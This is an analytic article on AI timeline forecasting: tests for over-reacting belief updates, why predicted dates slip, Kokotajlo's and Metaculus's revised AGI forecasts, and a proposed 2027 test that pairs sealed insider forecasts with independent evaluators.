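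*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test of whether people change their minds too much or too little. The test measures movement by squaring each change in a person's probability, p, and adding up the squares. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, a rational person's movement equals the reduction in their uncertainty.

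Clark starts with an uncertainty of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and will end with none, so his movement should average 0.24 across the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Clark's probability for the end of 2028 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens in 2027 | 30% | 60% → 100% | 0.16 |
| Happens in 2028 | 30% | 60% → 43% → 100% | 0.36 |
| Doesn't happen by then | 40% | 60% → 43% → 0% | 0.21 |

Suppose instead that he reacted to every headline and made eight swings between 60% and 20%. His movement would be 1.28, and a rational person who started at 60% would have less than a one-in-five chance of moving at least that much. That would be suspicious but not conclusive, so the test works best on many forecasts.

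In a 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and people whose forecasts moved unusually far on one event tended to do the same on others. Prices in a large sports-betting market moved by about the right amount. Most of the forecasters presumably had no financial stake in the events, so an AI insider who overreacts to news may be making a common mistake rather than being swayed by financial interest.

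### Why predicted dates slip

Many insiders give a date instead of a probability for a fixed year, and dates follow different rules. Suppose that in any year there is a constant 20% chance that AI research becomes fully automated. The probability that it still hasn't happened after t years is 0.8ᵗ, which reaches one half when

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1

A forecaster who knows the true odds will therefore give a median date 3.1 years away. If a year passes without the event, the odds for the coming years are unchanged, so the median is again 3.1 years away. After ten such years the date will have slipped by a decade, even though the forecaster was right about the odds. The probability of ten years without the event is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

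If the same forecaster gave a probability for a fixed deadline three years away, that probability would fall as time passed without the event, from 49% at the start to 36% after one year, 20% after two and zero at the deadline. Anyone could then score the forecast, but they couldn't score the sliding date because it never reaches a deadline.

A predicted date that keeps getting later is still evidence of error. Ten years without the event would have a probability of 82% if the true chance were 2% a year, but about 11% if it were 20%, so such a decade favours 2% over 20% by nearly 8 to 1. A single year without the event favours 2% by only 1.2 to 1.

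A sensible forecaster would move the predicted date further away if the event kept failing to happen. Someone who first thought the annual chance was equally likely to be 2% or 20% would put the median date about 8 years away. After ten years without the event, they would be fairly sure the chance was 2% and should put the median date about 28 years away. A forecast that stays at three years for decades is suspicious because the forecaster isn't learning from the delays.

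Dates alone can't prove that a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin show that for any series of reported expected values, however erratic, there are circumstances in which a rational person would probably produce it. A ten-year shift may be small for someone whose plausible dates run from 2030 to 2150 but large for someone who was sure of 2028. Forecasters should therefore publish a range as well as a central date. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the range, AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". The range might still widen if progress was slower than expected.

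### Kokotajlo's dates

Kokotajlo has published enough forecasts to show how revisions work in practice, but comparing them requires some care. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026), his group complained that newspapers had compared the mode of its old forecast, the single most likely year, with the median of its new one. The mode can be years earlier than the median if a forecaster thinks a long delay is possible.

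Some newspapers had also mistaken Lifland's model settings for Kokotajlo's view. AI Futures Project's new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier models had. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following *The Guardian*, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, but Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029.

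The table below separates three milestones and gives only his medians, except in the last row. An automated coder is an AI system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

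| Forecast made | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | – | 2027 |
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 |
| August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | – | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | About mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | – | "Likely" in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (whole team) |

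During 2025 his median for AGI moved back by about three and a half years. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, a year without it would have moved his median back by only one year, so he had evidently concluded that progress was slower than he had thought. He said so publicly, although he had just published *AI 2027* and newspapers treated the change as a retreat. The admission went against his interests, so it is good evidence that he had believed his earlier dates.

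His forecasts also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. His median was 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022 and had fallen to 2027 by that December. He may have learned something inside the company, picked up his colleagues' views or reacted to the release of ChatGPT in November. He resigned in April 2024, and his median was still 2027 in January 2025. So leaving made no immediate difference to his forecast, though he had kept his shares.

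In 2026 his dates moved earlier again, and by November they were close to where they had been in January 2025. He may have responded sensibly to new evidence in both directions, or he may have overreacted. To apply Augenblick and Rabin's test, we would need his probability for one fixed deadline at each point. If, for illustration, his chance of AGI by the end of 2027 went from 55% to 20% and then to 60%, his movement would already be 0.28, compared with an expected 0.25 for the whole period until the deadline, but a single series that far above average wouldn't prove he overreacted.

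Part of the change in 2026 may come from a new definition. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) announced that the group's forecasts would now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previous forecasts were unclear about this, so anyone who had allowed for delays from government intervention would now give an earlier date without expecting faster technical progress.

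Kokotajlo became more confident in August because three methods, using time horizons, coding speed and company revenue, gave him similar dates for an automated coder. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and a footnote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried to avoid this by not looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

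Kokotajlo's latest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interpreted that assessment as implying that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and the other authors' models had given even lower chances. Such a surprise should change a forecast a lot. But METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3, so the surprise may turn out smaller than it looked. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported only a small increase on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. If further data support the lower figures, Kokotajlo should push his dates back again.

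### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus combines forecasts from many volunteers, most of whom don't have an AI company to promote. Sarma and colleagues report that its forecasts for AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even on questions that require the AI to have skill with robots. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 as the date for the "first general AI system", about six years away. The forecasters had therefore stopped moving the date earlier and may have begun to move it later.

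The long fall in forecast dates looks more like a crowd reacting too slowly to evidence of progress than like fusion, whose date kept receding. Slow reactions would produce a run of changes in one direction. But the people who answer the question have changed over the years, and the dates alone can't settle which explanation is right.

Metaculus also has a question on "weakly general AI", whose July forecast was August 2028. A single system has to pass a type of Turing test, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The "first general AI system" has to do harder tasks, including assembling a model car with a robot. Comparing 2028 from one question with 2032 from the other would mix milestones, as the newspapers did with Kokotajlo. The date for the easier question could also move later just because nobody organises the Turing test.

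### A forecasting test for 2027

A single test could collect several of the table's observations. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), noted that forecasters still disagreed significantly even though measures of AI's research skills had improved. A larger test would need better tasks, more forecasters and a judge with access to unreleased models.

The tasks should come from real work at AI companies and elsewhere, and the set should stay fixed all year so that researchers can't change the result by giving AI harder tasks. Specialists who know each project should time the tasks. Where automatic tests aren't enough, people should grade the results without knowing whether a person or a machine produced them. Organisers would have to keep the tasks secret so that companies couldn't train models on them. With a success rate near 50%, the margin of error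 is about 7 percentage points for 200 tasks and about 25 for 15 tasks, the size of the hard set that the expert panel got wrong.

Insiders and outsiders should register their probabilities in January, and the outsiders should include evaluators who have used the same unreleased models. AI forecasters could form another group. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They own no shares in AI companies, but some run on models that those companies built. About a year ago, they also did significantly worse on conditional questions, which matters because many insiders' forecasts assume that nobody slows down.

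To test sincerity, the organisers could randomly split the insiders into two equal groups, publish one group's forecasts immediately under their names, and seal the other's until 2028. They would tell everyone which group they were in before asking for forecasts. If the named group predicted faster progress on average, some of its members were probably adjusting their answers for an audience. The effect might be hard to see. If individual forecasts typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points, the organisers would need about 400 people in each group to detect a 5-point difference reliably, or fewer if each person answered many questions.

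The judge should be free to publish the results without a company's permission. METR comes closest to this role now, and no METR employee held shares in Anthropic during its assessment. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the assessment's co-authors a job while it was under way. The co-author declined, and METR's rules now require people in that position to withdraw from the project. Evaluators still depend on the companies for access, unlike the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares them.

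Outside evaluators' access to unreleased models has improved. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access much like an employee's, and Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators. The judge should score each company's best model, released or not. Otherwise a company could make a correct forecast look wrong by delaying a launch.

Capability and impact need separate questions. Here are four, with thresholds based on published forecasts:

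| Question | Kind | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, will a model succeed on 80% of real tasks that take a specialist eight hours? | Capability | The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert expected eight hours on software tasks by 2030 |
| By the end of 2027, will a model complete half of the tasks that take two working weeks? | Capability | Anthropic's June 2026 statement about tasks that take weeks |
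| By the end of 2027, will AI working alone do better research in a month than top researchers without AI, given equal computing power? | Capability | The superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 |
| By the end of August 2027, will AI do most of a random sample of tasks at law and accounting firms, with nobody redoing the work? | Impact | Suleyman's forecast of 12 to 18 months |

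The eight-hour question would help distinguish between two views that seem to conflict. Forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks think the best models may already have an 80% time horizon of more than eight hours. Naam puts the figure for real work at OpenAI at 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings. Even on the fast trend of four months per doubling, that would take 20 months, so a model would reach eight hours only in mid-2028. A clear success in 2027 would be strong evidence against Naam's view that performance on real work is falling further behind the forecasts.

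People who follow the subject closely give the question about research roughly even odds. Lifland and his co-authors think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%. One result would reveal little about which of them is better calibrated, so the test should include several dozen smaller questions with deadlines throughout the year.

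The organisers must also define a slowdown beforehand, or forecasters who turn out wrong will be tempted to blame one. For example, they could void the conditional questions only if a law or an agreement between companies stops the largest training runs for at least three months. Forecasters should separately estimate how likely such a stop is.

Suppose insiders gave the eight-hour question an average of 70% under their own names and 65% in sealed forecasts, while evaluators with the same access gave it 40%. Deliberate exaggeration would account for about 5 points of the 30-point gap. The other 25 could come from motivated reasoning, or from optimists choosing to work at AI companies. If the evaluators also said 65%, the insiders' interests probably wouldn't explain their sealed forecasts, and if AI then failed the tasks, those forecasts would look more like a shared honest mistake.

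### The cost of waiting

The results would arrive in 2028, which may be too late. Lifland and colleagues think it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, because companies aren't on track to make one safe. If they are right, a government that waits for decisive evidence will lose the chance to act before it gets that evidence.

Sarma and colleagues point out, though, that defence planners prepare for plausible, serious threats without first agreeing on how likely they are, and recommend naming in advance the observations that would make officials reconsider. Examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Evaluators could check for both during 2027 and report quarterly.

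A small probability can also justify a precaution. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both buy it, without needing to settle their disagreement first.

But the size of a loss doesn't make it more likely. A person who says 50% instead of 5% because the danger is so terrible has counted the danger twice, once in the probability and again in the size of the loss. A precaution that costs $20 billion is worth buying at 50% but not at 5%, so a listener deciding whether to buy it needs the forecaster's actual estimate. Urgency is a reason to gather evidence faster. Mother Jones reports that Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate most urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence.

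Plans should also allow for the forecast to be wrong. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

Acting on the warnings could make it impossible to collect some of the evidence about them. If governments or companies stopped training new models, nobody could score the forecasts that assumed development would continue at full speed. Evaluators could still run the fixed tasks on existing models and check whether the companies had described those models accurately.
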